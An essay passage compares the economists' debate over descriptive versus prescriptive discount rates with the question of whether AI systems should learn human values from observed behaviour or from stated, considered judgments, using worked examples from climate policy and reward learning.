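# Revealed Behaviour or Stated Judgment: Where an AI Should Learn Human Values

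## The dispute over discounting and the question it poses for AI

Discounting is the method economists use to compare costs and benefits that fall at different times. An analyst picks a yearly percentage, the social discount rate, and reduces each future gain or loss by that percentage for every year until it occurs. Governments use these rates when they decide whether a dam, a nuclear waste store or a cut in carbon emissions is worth its price today. Economists have argued for decades about where the percentage should come from. Some infer it from people's financial behaviour, using the returns they accept on savings, loans and investments, while others derive it from ethical arguments about how much people in the future should count.

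People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar choice. They want those systems to act on human values, which a system can learn from records of what people do or from what people say is right. The economists have debated their version of this choice for longer and have quantified their disagreement, so their dispute is a good place to start.

How much it is worth paying today to prevent climate change from causing a $1 million loss in a hundred years, in today's prices, depends on the discount rate. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government, used a rate of 1.4% a year. Dividing $1 million by 1.014 a hundred times gives about $249,000. Kelleher (2017), in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, attributes a rate of roughly 6% to William Nordhaus, the Yale economist behind DICE,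 a well-known model of the climate and the economy. At 6%, the same calculation gives about $2,900. Stern's rate would therefore justify spending $100,000 on a flood barrier that prevented the loss, while Nordhaus's would not justify spending even $5,000.

Both calculations assume the same flood, and *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the field by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, traces the two men's disagreement over how much climate action pays almost entirely to their discount rates. Even small differences in the rate matter over a long period. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) calculated the present value of one unit of money fifty years away: 0.61 at a rate of 1%, 0.14 at 4%, 0.08 at 5% and less than 0.01 at 10%, which was the United States government's official rate for twenty years. Arrow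 added that the step from 4% to 5% makes a considerable difference, and that no reasoning is likely to distinguish between those two rates.

### The Ramsey rule

Most of the argument centers on one formula, named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who wrote about optimal saving in 1928. It gives the amount of consumption society should be willing to give up today for one more unit in year t.

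Write u(c) for the well-being a person gets from consuming an amount c, and u′(c) for the extra well-being from one more unit. Giving up k units today, when consumption is c₀, costs k × u′(c₀). An extra unit in year t, when consumption is c_t, brings u′(c_t). A planner who gives later well-being less weight simply because it is later multiplies that gain by e^(−δt). The trade breaks even when the two sides match:

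k = e^(−δt) × u′(c_t) / u′(c₀)

Two assumptions finish the job. Consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, so that c_t = c₀ × e^(gt). And the value of an extra unit falls as people get richer at a steady pace η, so that u′(c) = c^(−η). The ratio on the right then becomes e^(−ηgt), and the break-even amount is

k = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

which shrinks every year at the rate

**r = δ + ηg**

Here r is the social discount rate. The first term, δ, is pure time preference, which gives future well-being less weight only because it comes later. With a positive δ, a headache in 2126 matters less than an identical headache today. The second term depends on how rich people will be. If g is positive, people in the future will be richer, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. How much less depends on η, the elasticity of marginal utility. Someone with twice the consumption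 gets half as much from an extra dollar at η = 1, and a quarter as much at η = 2.

Arrow thought the ηg term was fairly uncontroversial and δ very controversial. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics*, sort the inputs differently. They treat g as a fact about the world, although an uncertain one that analysts have to project far ahead, and δ and η as the inputs that depend on values.

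The table shows the inputs several economists used in the rule. Greaves supplies those for Stern, Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist who criticised Stern's review. The two rows for Arrow use his own tentative figures, one with slower growth and one with faster growth. The last column applies each rate to the $1 million loss, compounding once a year.

| Economist | δ (% a year) | η | g (% a year) | r (% a year) | $1 million in 100 years, valued today |
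|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern, 2007 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | $249,000 |
| Arrow, slower growth | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 | $63,000 |
| Arrow, faster growth | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | $20,000 |
| Nordhaus, 2008 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | $7,600 |
| Weitzman, 2007 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | $2,900 |

Greaves gives Nordhaus's discount rate as 5%, while Kelleher gives it as roughly 6%. The difference is worth a few thousand dollars in the example, too little to change the overall comparison. Both figures are also out of date. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) use a rate that starts at 4.5% in 2020, falls to 3.4% by 2100 and averages 3.9%. A constant 3.9% would value the loss at about $22,000, still less than a tenth of Stern's figure.

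Stern and Nordhaus are 3.6 percentage points apart in the table, but only 0.9 of those points come from δ, the disagreement about whether future people count for less. The rest comes from ηg, and part of that is a disagreement about forecasts. If Nordhaus used Stern's growth rate of 1.3%, his discount rate would drop from 5% to 3.6% without any change in his values. A French government report of 2005, also in Greaves's survey, set δ at zero and still arrived at 4% for horizons under thirty years, because it put both η and g at 2. It is therefore hard to tell from the final rate alone whether someone cares little about the future or expects it to be rich.

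### Descriptive and prescriptive

The names for the two camps come from a chapter that Arrow and five co-authors wrote for the 1995 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) restates the distinction. Under the prescriptive approach, analysts ask what discount rate people should apply, while under the descriptive approach they ask what rate savers and investors do apply. According to the 1995 *Summary for Policymakers*, the prescriptive approach tends to give rates between 0.5% and 3%, and the descriptive approach gives 3% to 6%. The summary has its own version of the worked case, in which $1,000 of damage a century away is worth $370 at 1% and $7.60 at 5%. It says that how best to choose a rate "is, and will likely remain, an unresolved question in economics."

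A quarter of a century later, Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, still found the field split over the relative importance of markets and ethics. Philosophers all favour the prescriptive approach, as far as Kelleher knows, while economists are divided.

The two camps use the Ramsey rule in opposite directions. A prescriptive economist argues for values of δ and η, adds a growth forecast and calculates r. Nordhaus, as Kelleher describes his method, sets r equal to the return available in real investment markets and then works out values of δ and η that would produce it. (Many pairs of δ and η fit a single observed r, which is one of several problems with calibration.) In the latest revision of his model, Barrage and Nordhaus lowered δ from 1.5% to 1% and raised η from 1.45 to 1.5 because market interest rates had fallen in recent years. They call these numbers normative parameters,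 and lowering δ increased the weight their model gives to the well-being of later generations. A descriptive economist would say this is how the method ought to work, since the model is meant to track the economy as it is. A prescriptive economist would say that interest rates are the wrong kind of reason for changing that weight.

Kelleher calls the labels quite imperfect because both camps recommend policies, so a "descriptive" economist does much more than describe. In practice, economists also mix the two approaches. Kelleher and Wagner report that the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta complained that Stern argued philosophically about δ but used studies of consumer behaviour to support a fairly low η. Dasgupta thought this combination was neither good economics nor good philosophy.

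The labels "descriptive" and "prescriptive" refer to where an economist looks for evidence, and either approach can produce a high or low discount rate. Arrow reasoned ethically and arrived at 3% or 4%, well above Stern's rate. He also pointed out that an investor who held only short-term United States Treasury bills, about the safest asset available, would have earned an average real return of 1% between 1889 and 1978. A descriptive economist who took that as the relevant market rate would have a discount rate below Stern's.

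### How an AI can learn values

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes alignment as the task of making sure that AI systems match human values and stay open to human control. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning: the system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The reward signal defines the system's goal. In a board game, a programmer can write the signal in one line, with a point for a win and nothing for a loss. Nobody has a formula for good advice to a worried parent, so developers have to get that signal from people somehow.

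One way for an AI to learn human values is to watch what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would best explain someone's observed actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Suppose a financial assistant sees its user turn down every offer to swap $100 today for $103 next year, but accept every offer of $107. The goals that explain this pattern include a personal discount rate between 3% and 7%.

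Real users are less consistent and will take $105 on Monday but refuse it on Tuesday. Researchers usually handle this by assuming noisy-rational choice, in which people pick better options more often but make random errors. Commonly, the chance of picking an option is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the option's value to the person and β measures how reliable the person's choices are. If β is zero, the choices are random and carry no information about values. The person nearly always takes the best option when β is large, so researchers can learn a lot about their values from a few choices.

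This looks very much like Nordhaus's procedure. He infers the δ and η that would explain observed returns, and the learning system infers a reward from observed actions. Both results are revealed preferences, which an observer infers from choices by assuming that people choose what they prefer. The likeness is an analogy, though, and Nordhaus, Stern and Arrow, who were writing about climate policy, did not propose it.

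The other way to learn what people value is to ask them. A user can type an instruction, or a developer can write a list of principles, such as a rule against helping with fraud, and train the system to follow them, often by having another model grade the system's responses against the list. These answers, instructions and principles are stated preferences. Some are also considered judgments, meaning views about what is right or best that people reach after information and reflection. Many are not, because people can state a preference without thinking about it.

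Then there are ratings, which developers of chatbots have used heavily. Training on human feedback works roughly like this:

1. The AI writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers collect a large number of these picks and train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score.
3. They train the AI by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

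To turn raters' choices into scores, developers commonly assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance. Training uses this formula to infer scores from choices, so if raters choose A in 73 comparisons out of 100, training pushes A's score to about one point above B's.

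A rating is partly something people do and partly something people say. The formula above applies the noisy-rational model to a pair of options, so it treats the rater as making a choice, much like a shopper choosing between two brands. But the rater is also stating that one answer is better, often under written instructions about what "better" means. Unlike a shopper, who takes the product home, a rater usually doesn't have to live with the answer, because the medical advice or the cover letter is for someone else. Still, a rater working quickly through a queue of comparisons has not reflected much either.

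Ratings fall between behaviour and considered judgment. Developers can move them closer to behaviour by logging which of two drafts a user copies into an email, which resembles a purchase record. They can move ratings closer to considered judgment by giving raters source documents, time and the chance to revise.

### Source and question

Evidence about human values can differ in its source, which is either an act or a statement, and in the question the person was answering, which is either what they want for themselves or what society should do. The usual contrast merges these distinctions by treating behaviour as showing what people want for themselves and statements as showing what they think is right. All four combinations exist, as the table shows. This fourfold division is an addition to the economists' scheme.

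| | What I want for myself | What society should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Paying part of a salary into a pension | Voting for a party that promises a carbon tax |
| **Statement** | Telling a survey how much one plans to save next year | Telling a survey how much the government should spend now to prevent floods in 2126 |

The discounting dispute mostly compares behaviour such as pension saving with moral views about public policy, so the source of evidence and the question change at the same time. Suppose market returns point to a discount rate of 5% and ethical reflection points to 1.4%. People may be falling short of their own standards, believing the future matters but spending the money anyway. Or the two rates may not conflict, because a person can discount her own retirement at 5% a year and consistently hold that a government should not discount other people's lives at that rate.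 Comparing markets with moral argument cannot show which explanation is right. That would require holding the question fixed and varying the source, or the reverse.

Arrow partly recognised this. He noted that some of our saving goes to our heirs, so we already discount other people's welfare as well as our own in everyday economic life. Yet he also held that cutting emissions is a moral obligation rather than a matter of self-interest, since later generations will feel the consequences. He credited several economists of the 1960s, including Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin, with the idea that people care about others both now and in the future. Such a person might save little on their own but still vote for a programme that makes everyone save more.

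Voting does not fit neatly into the usual contrast between behaviour and stated judgment, because a vote is an act but concerns society. Votes are imprecise evidence, since a party's programme bundles hundreds of policies together. Still, they show that behaviour can be evidence of something other than private wants.

Data for AI systems fall into the same four groups. A user's click on a video is an act about a private want, while the instruction "Keep your replies short" is a statement about one. A rater who judges whether a chatbot should help write a misleading political advert makes a statement about what society should allow, as does a developer who writes a principle on the subject. Acts such as votes and charitable donations also bear on the public question, but a click log contains few of them.

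Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that most technical discussion of alignment concerns one person and one AI agent, and they call for more thought about aligning systems with a range of different voices. The distinction between the two questions matters less in the one-person case. An assistant that learns from its user's habits how long an email should be is using private evidence for a private purpose. A developer who uses the same kind of evidence from millions of users to decide what the public ought to read is answering a different question, even though the source is still behaviour. Surveying people about what they like to read would not solve this problem, because their answers would still be evidence of private preferences.

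### Where the comparison is loose

Arrow's lecture illustrates the prescriptive approach, which does not rest on opinion polls. He reasoned that markets do not record ethical judgments, so an economist has to fall back on introspection. He began with the principle that all generations deserve equal treatment, which implies a δ of zero. In a simple model that Ramsey had solved, the best share of income to save is then 1/η. Arrow took 1.5 as the upper end of the available estimates for η, so the principle would require saving at least two thirds of all income. He found this an unacceptable strain on any generation, concluded that δ must be positive, and settled very tentatively on about 1%.

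Here one economist weighed a principle against an intuition and gave up part of the principle, without using a survey. An AI that learns from the considered judgments of a thousand people is learning from something different, since most of them will never have met the argument about saving rates and might not be persuaded by it if they had. Kelleher and Wagner define the prescriptive position by its use of moral reasoning that does not depend on observation, and a tally of what people believe is an observation. So a good case for prescriptive discounting does not by itself justify training AI on what people say. For example, a philosopher could hold that δ is zero and expect most of the public to disagree.

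A discount rate is also a single number, so Stern and Nordhaus can say exactly how far apart they are, but even that takes a lot of simplifying. As Greaves explains, the standard model combines rice, books and clean air into one quantity called consumption, gives everybody the same utility function and ignores inequality between people alive at the same time. Values such as honesty, privacy and kindness have no comparable unit. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that a quality such as compassion is a standing disposition, a matter of what an agent would do across many circumstances. Two developers who disagree about compassion cannot measure their disagreement by subtracting one answer from the other. Exact comparisons between behaviour and judgment are therefore more likely on narrow questions, such as how much to save, than on values as a whole.

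The last difference is that trading pushes people's marginal preferences towards a common price, and nothing does this for clicks. Millner and Heal set out the ideal case, in which everyone trades in complete and competitive markets until their own rate of exchange between present and future consumption equals the market's. The market rate then reflects every trader's preferences at the margin. They stress how special these conditions are, and real markets fall well short of them. On a platform, a person who spends six hours a day leaves far more data than one who visits on Sundays, and no process brings their preferences into line.

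An interest rate also shows what investments can earn, which matters to a government whatever anyone's values are. A government considering a flood barrier that returns 2%, for example, needs to know if the same money would grow at 5% in a fund. Kelleher notes that Nordhaus sometimes defends market rates as a measure of what else the money could do. This argument has no obvious counterpart for an AI learning from clicks, because a click shows only what somebody picked from a menu.

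## The case for learning values from behaviour

Economists who infer values from behaviour rely on a theory that the American economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938. Samuelson wanted to explain what shoppers buy without mentioning utility, the inner satisfaction that earlier theories assumed and nobody could observe. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals a preference for A over B. To be consistent, she must then never buy B when she can afford A.

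Suppose coffee and tea both cost $2 a packet. A shopper with $20 buys eight packets of coffee and two of tea, though the same money would have bought four of coffee and six of tea. The next week coffee drops to $1, tea rises to $3, and she spends $22 on four coffees and six teas, though last week's basket would now cost $14. Her choices contradict each other, because she could afford both baskets each week and chose a different one each time. If a shopper's purchases never contradict one another, even through longer chains of comparisons, an economist can describe her as acting on a stable set of preferences.

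That description leaves open whether her choices are good for her, or whether a government should copy them. In 1937 Samuelson published the model of discounting that many economists still use for individual choice, and in the same article he disavowed any link between the utility in the model and welfare.

Inferring what a government should do from what people choose requires a further principle, consumer sovereignty, which holds that consumers' own choices should decide what the economy provides. In *Discounting the Future*, the philosopher John Broome (1994) says many economists take this to mean that people may pursue whatever aims they like, and that a public authority should use the values people attach to things, whatever their reasons. The economist Robert Hahn, quoted by the legal scholar Douglas Kysar, extended the idea to time. He wrote that consumers are not indifferent between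 a dollar's worth of a good today and a dollar's worth next year, so analysts need discount rates to reflect that preference.

The position therefore combines a claim about evidence (choices show what people value) with a claim about policy (public decisions should follow those values). Its defenders make four main arguments, which support different parts of the position.

### Choices cost something

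People can say in a survey that the future matters enormously without giving anything up, but saving for it may mean going without a holiday. They also tend to overstate in surveys how much they would actually pay for things, which economists call hypothetical bias.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applies this reasoning to climate change in *How Best Help Distant Future?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He was answering the journalist Charles Mann, who had argued that people do care about future generations but are bewildered by how to help them. Someone worried about global warming could lobby for collective action now, or save money for people to spend later on whatever problems they have. Saving is easier to think through, because resources will be useful whatever goes wrong. Savings also grow, typically by about 5% a year in Hanson's estimate, which would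 turn $1 into roughly $17,000 over 200 years. Saving should therefore look better the further in the future the people one wants to help will live.

Yet people show far more interest in lobbying. Hanson concludes that they don't care much about the distant future, and that they use concern about warming, perhaps unconsciously, as cover for other political aims.

This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Hanson grants that saving loses some of its advantage if preventing damage is cheaper than coping with it, or if collective action works better than personal action. Both are plausible for climate change, where one person's savings make almost no difference, so people can save little on their own and still care a good deal.

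The argument also supports some behavioural data much better than others. A pension contribution costs real money, while a click takes about a second. The argument therefore gives AI developers little reason to prefer click logs to surveys, because clicking takes almost as little effort as stating an opinion.

### Knowledge people cannot put into words

People also act on knowledge they could not write down. Broome's account of market prices shows how an observer might learn it. Suppose an hour's work pays $10 and a bottle of wine costs $5. Someone who values two bottles more than an hour of leisure will work more and buy more wine. As she does, she values extra wine less and leisure more, and she stops when two bottles and an hour are worth the same to her. Everyone else does the same, so the price ratio reflects a trade-off they all share, without anyone having to describe it.

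The philosopher Derek Parfit had suggested that economists could instead list future costs and benefits by date, without using a discount rate. Broome thought this would usually be hopeless, because the analyst would have to trace the effects of every load of timber or concrete through the whole economy. Prices summarise that information in a usable form, and he judged the price method "a hundred times more practical."

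Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), two computer scientists at Berkeley, started *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* from a similar problem, which is that the designer of an AI system may have only a rough idea of the reward that would produce good behaviour. One of their examples is driving well. Many people can do it, but few could say how many seconds of delay they would accept to give a cyclist an extra metre of space. A system that watches good drivers can try to work out the answer.

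Ng and Russell also discuss a foraging bee, which may weigh nectar against flight distance, time and the danger from wind and predators. The example depends on the bee having to give something up. When it passes a nearby flower to reach a richer one, it spends more time and takes more risk, and an observer can estimate from this how much the nectar matters.

Ng and Russell's method searches for a reward under which the observed action is at least as good as every alternative in every situation. Many rewards meet this condition, so they favoured simple ones under which any departure from the observed behaviour would greatly reduce the agent's reward. They tried this on a five-by-five grid, where an agent headed for one corner but sometimes slipped in a random direction, and recovered a reward close to the true one. They looked for the goal because it carries over to new situations better than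 a copy of the agent's movements does. For example, a system that has only memorised a driver's steering is likely to drive badly on an unfamiliar road.

Russell later made behaviour central to a general proposal for safe AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, should start out uncertain about what they are, and should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. But he treats behaviour as evidence of preferences, so he can allow for people choosing badly. His example is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Some of Lee's moves guaranteed his defeat, but a machine would be wrong to infer that he wanted to lose. To learn what he wanted, it has to account for the limits on how many moves ahead a person can foresee.

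Russell's view departs from Samuelson's theory, in which a preference is just a consistent pattern of choice. For Russell, a low savings rate might show that people care little about their old age, or it might be a mistake, like a losing move in a game. He also defines behaviour more broadly than the purchases and savings that economists study. He includes what people say and the enormous written record of people doing things and other people getting upset about it, so his principle does not really favour actions over statements.

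The argument from unspoken knowledge is probably strongest where people practise a skill and soon see the results, as drivers do. It is probably weaker for retirement saving, which people can't practise because they retire only once, and for choices that affect people in 2126, because nobody alive now will see how those turn out. Markets also don't price everything. Broome points out that no market sets a price for saving lives as one does for timber, so an interest rate from the timber market gives no reason to value future lives less.

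### Keeping the analyst's ethics out

Even someone who doubts that markets reveal wisdom might prefer them to the moral opinions of an economist. Nordhaus made this case in his 2007 review of Stern's report. He charged Stern with taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" (quoted by Kelleher and Wagner) and called his approach Government House utilitarianism, a phrase that evokes colonial officials who ruled by a moral theory their subjects did not share. He wrote in the same review that the rates philosophers, economists or the British government find acceptable "are irrelevant to determining the appropriate discount rate to use." Weitzman similarly complained that economists should distinguish their own preference for apples over oranges from other people's. Some economists add that following the public's preferences is more democratic.

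Nordhaus compared the economist to a marine biologist, who can study what acidification does to sea life without judging whether it is fair for some creatures to eat others. An economist can likewise use the world's actual savings rates and incomes without approving of them.

The comparison works well for forecasting. To predict how much people will invest under a carbon tax, the economist needs to know how impatient they actually are, even if that impatience is regrettable. But Nordhaus also uses his model to find the best path for emissions, and the comparison with a biologist fits that use less well. A biologist could not work out how many fish of each species should survive from their eating habits alone.

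Kelleher and Wagner raise a more technical objection. The Ramsey rule works only if total welfare is the sum of well-being in each period. Economists justify that sum with axioms, and one well-known set rules out nearly all cases in which consumption in one period affects the value of consumption in another. Such cases are common. For example, a piano is worth more to someone who has already paid for years of lessons. An economist would therefore not arrive at the sum by observing consumers, and anyone who uses it has already relied on abstract reasoning about what makes one future better than another. Kelleher and Wagner ask why such reasoning should be acceptable for choosing the formula but not for choosing δ and η.

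A defender can reply that we should use reason to choose the form and take the numbers from the public. Kelleher describes a more modest defence, which he considers the only viable one for economists who take δ from the present generation's behaviour. They can say they are working out what that generation's preferences imply, and leave open whether acting on those preferences would be right. This defence is honest and useful, but economists who adopt it can no longer claim to be recommending a policy.

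AI developers cannot keep their own values out of a model either. A team that trains a model on clicks has decided whose clicks to include, how much to trust them, and whether a late-night binge counts as much as a considered purchase. Behavioural data can still limit how much the team imposes its views, just as a market rate stops an economist from picking whatever discount rate δ suits a favourite policy.

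### What the money could have done instead

The last argument would matter even to someone who put no faith in people's choices. Its core, as given in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, is that analysts should judge a project against the returns available elsewhere. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year simply because its owner can invest it. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, notes that one attraction of this reasoning is that nobody has to compare one person's well-being with another's.

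Kelleher tests the argument with a government project that costs $100 now and delivers $1,000 of environmental benefits in 100 years. Suppose financial markets pay 6% a year.

1. The government could invest the $100 instead. After 100 years it would have $100 × 1.06^100, or about $33,900.
2. It could also match the project's benefit by investing just $2.95, since $2.95 × 1.06^100 is about $1,000.
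3. Discounting the $1,000 at 6% gives the same $2.95. Subtracting the $100 cost leaves −$97.05, so the project fails.

(Kelleher's own figures, roughly $40,000 and $2.50, are what continuous compounding would give.) This should trouble anyone who cares about people a century from now, because the project gives them $1,000 when the same money could have given them nearly $34,000.

Nordhaus made a version of this argument in which no generation loses. As Kelleher recounts it, the present generation cuts emissions along the path that Nordhaus's model recommends and borrows enough to cover its own costs. Later generations inherit the debt and a better climate. They are still better off, because the cuts raise future output by more than enough to repay the debt. Stern's lower discount rate does not guarantee this, because it can justify cuts that earn less than the interest on the debt.

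Broome found a serious flaw in this use of market returns. The 6% is a private return, so it counts the money that reaches the investor but not the harm to everyone else. Most private investment raises greenhouse gas emissions, which climate policy is meant to price. Correcting the return for this harm would itself require a discount rate, because the harm falls at different dates.

For instance, suppose the $100 pays for part of a cement works whose emissions do $100,000 of damage in year 200. Discounted back to year 100 at 6%, that damage is about $295, which is tiny compared with the investment's $33,900 return. At 1%, it is about $37,000, which is more than the return. The analyst cannot tell whether the investment helped until she has decided how to weigh the damage, so she cannot use the investment's return to make that decision. Kelleher calls the objection a decisive reason not to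 use private returns as the social discount rate.

This doesn't mean governments can ignore what their money might have earned. They can count the consumption people forgo as one of the project's costs, then weigh consumption at different dates at whatever rate they think is right. The table shows this calculation for Kelleher's project at Stern's 1.4% and at the market's 6%, leaving aside harm from emissions.

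| What would have happened to the $100 | Cost of the project today, at 1.4% | Cost of the project today, at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| People would have spent it this year | $100 | $100 |
| Investors would have spent $6 of returns every year, forever | $429 | $100 |
| A fund would have held it for 100 years and then spent it all | $8,400 | $100 |
| **Value today of the project's $1,000 benefit** | **$249** | **$2.95** |

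The market rate of 6% is a convenient shortcut because the cost is $100 in every row, so the analyst never has to ask where the money would have gone. At Stern's rate of 1.4%, the project passes if people would otherwise have spent the $100 on dinner, but fails if they would have invested it. A low discount rate therefore leads to the waste that Nordhaus's side worries about only if the analyst leaves out forgone returns.

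The third row also depends on somebody running the fund. Hanson has heard that a few American states make it cheap to set up trusts that accumulate money for centuries, but a government that rejects a climate project rarely puts the money into such a trust. A reader commenting on Hanson's post also objects that savings are a claim on what an economy can produce, so a German citizen who donated a lifetime's savings to the government near the end of the Second World War would not have added any workers or steel.

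Money also cannot replace everything. Revesz and Shahabian (2011), in *Climate Change and Future Generations*, object that calls for this kind of discounting generally ignore irreversible damage and whether other goods can substitute for what is lost. Broome similarly argues that investment can turn timber today into more timber next year but cannot turn one beautiful valley into two, so even someone who used market prices consistently would not discount the valley at the timber rate.

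### Two rates for two questions

The American economists Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams (2012) argued in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation* that much of the dispute comes from using one rate for two purposes. They distinguish a finance-equivalent rate, which reflects the return on capital, from a social-welfare-equivalent rate, which reflects how much consumption at different dates contributes to welfare. Analysts can use the finance-equivalent rate to test whether the people who gain from a policy could fully compensate those who lose. To find out whether the policy makes society better off, they need the social-welfare-equivalent rate and an ethical view.

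The $100,000 barrier against the $1 million flood fails a cost-benefit test at a finance-equivalent rate of 6% but passes at a social-welfare-equivalent rate of 1.4%, assuming the $100,000 would otherwise have gone on ordinary consumption. These results are compatible because building the barrier is better than doing nothing, but putting $2,900 into a fund that earned 6% for the flood's victims would be better still, if the fund could last and money could make good the loss.

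Kelleher suspects that Nordhaus was asking the compensation question. A United States government working group did ask it in 2010, when it gave compensation as one reason for relying mainly on market rates to calculate the damage from a ton of carbon. Kelleher finds the test badly flawed as a guide to policy. A policy passes if the winners *could* compensate the losers, but if they don't, the world may be no better than before. Sometimes a change and its reversal both pass the test.

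Millner and Heal's formula for whether a small project improves social welfare requires more than market prices, even in their ideal economy with perfect markets. The analyst multiplies each gain or loss by the market price for its date and by a weight for the person who receives it. The project improves welfare only if the total is above zero. Each weight depends on how much an extra dollar does for the person and how much society cares about their well-being, and society's view of whose well-being matters has to come from somewhere other than trading.

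Interest rates may not even be good evidence of how patient people are. In Broome's example, a forest owner who waits a year can harvest 5% more timber, so the price today of next year's timber settles about 5% below the price of this year's. Broome attributes this mainly to technology, since buyers adjust to the price. A person who cares equally about herself at 40 and at 70 will plan to consume more at 70, until an extra unit at 70 is worth less to her than one at 40. Her valuation of goods then matches the market's, even though her rate of pure time preference (δ) is zero.

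These economists were not writing about AI, but their distinction also applies to AI planners. A planner needs a model that predicts the results of each action and a reward that scores those results. Market returns belong in the model. A planner advising a coastal city should account for the fact that $2,900 invested today could grow to $1 million in a century, and check whether any institution would hold the money that long and then pay the people whose homes flood. If one would, and if money could replace what those people lose, the planner should recommend the fund over the barrier, however much weight its reward gives them. If no such institution exists, the city has to choose between the barrier and the flood. A planner that had learned a 6% discount rate as part of its reward would still reject the barrier, leaving the people of 2126 without the barrier or the money.

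## The case for learning values from considered judgment

A planner can learn from market returns what $2,900 will grow into by 2126, but not how much the people alive then should count. Moral philosophers who have written about discounting broadly agree that everyone should count equally, which means a pure time preference (δ) of zero.

### Equal weight for every generation

Their main argument is that moral judgments must be impartial, treating two people differently only if some difference between them matters morally. Wealth might matter, so an impartial planner can keep the ηg term in the Ramsey rule. A birth date doesn't seem to matter any more than a birthplace. Broome (1992) argued in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* that a universal point of view must be impartial about time. Ramsey, whom Arrow quotes, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed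 it to weak imagination.

In a 1992 essay against the social discount rate, Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen imagined a twenty-one-year-old who learns that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. With δ at 1% a year, a planner in Cleopatra's time would have given her death about a billionth of the weight of an immediate death.

Greaves describes another of Cowen's arguments, which uses the Pareto principle: a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, and her life would go slightly better in the next, with no effect on anyone else. By the Pareto principle, the later life is better. But at a δ of 1% a life a hundred years later counts for only 37% as much, so the planner prefers the worse one. (The example needs the same Sarah to be possible in both centuries,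 which is hard to picture.)

A positive δ also causes problems when the planner looks back. If it applies to the past too, a death in 1526 was about 150 times as bad as a death today. If it applies only to the future, the planner will foreseeably regret some decisions. Greaves's example is Ben, who values a doughnut 60% less for each day he has to wait, but fully values doughnuts he has already eaten. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, because 0.4 is more than 2 × 0.16. By Wednesday he wishes he had chosen two, and he could have predicted this on Monday. Greaves thinks this is arguably less serious than abandoning a plan halfway through, since Ben never tries to reverse his choice.

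Stern accepted the case for impartiality but still used a δ of 0.1%. He assumed a 0.1% chance each year that something other than climate change would wipe out humanity, which adds up to nearly 10% over a century. His δ therefore accounts for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit, while giving full weight to anyone who is. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, points out that the same reasoning should produce a higher figure, because events short of extinction can also stop a policy from working.

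### Savings as evidence about δ

People who hold this view know that savers are impatient, but they deny that this impatience bears on how much future people should count.

Some economists explain impatience as a defect. Arthur Pigou, another Cambridge economist, wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective." If he was right, an economist who infers δ from savings is measuring that defect. His explanation can't establish impartiality over time, though, because impatience is a defect only if later well-being matters as much as present well-being.

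A better reason is that people save mostly for their own later lives, so their saving gives little evidence of how they may justifiably treat other people's lives. Greaves lists Nordhaus himself among the economists who draw this distinction. Savings left to heirs are more relevant, but parents are choosing for their own children, whereas a climate policy affects everyone's children.

Even within one life, savings reflect only a person's present preferences. Pigou noticed that a man who would rather spend this year than next will want to spend next year when it comes. Making him wait frustrates his present preference and satisfies his later one, but only the present one shows up in today's market. Caplin and Leahy (2023), in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, argue that the absence of people's future selves from today's choices may justify a social discount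 rate below the market's.

### Consumers and citizens

Someone could reject all of this and let δ follow the preferences of people alive today, but still think that private savings reveal the wrong preferences. Stephen Marglin held roughly this position in 1963. Pigou had wanted the state to act as a trustee for the unborn, whereas Marglin took it as axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Yet he thought that people might save little alone and still willingly join a scheme in which everyone saved more. Sen (1967) analysed this as the isolation paradox in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*.

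In a small example with invented numbers, ten people live on a street, and each can put $100 into a fund that will pay $300 to people a century from now. Ana, one of the ten, gives a weight of 1 to a dollar for herself, 0.2 to a dollar for someone a century from now, and 0.1 to a dollar for a neighbour today. The table shows how she values each outcome.

| Who saves | Ana's own cost | Neighbours' cost, as Ana weighs it | Future benefit, as Ana weighs it | Total |
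|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Only Ana | −100 | 0 | +60 | **−40** |
| All ten | −100 | −90 | +600 | **+410** |
| Everyone except Ana | 0 | −90 | +540 | **+450** |

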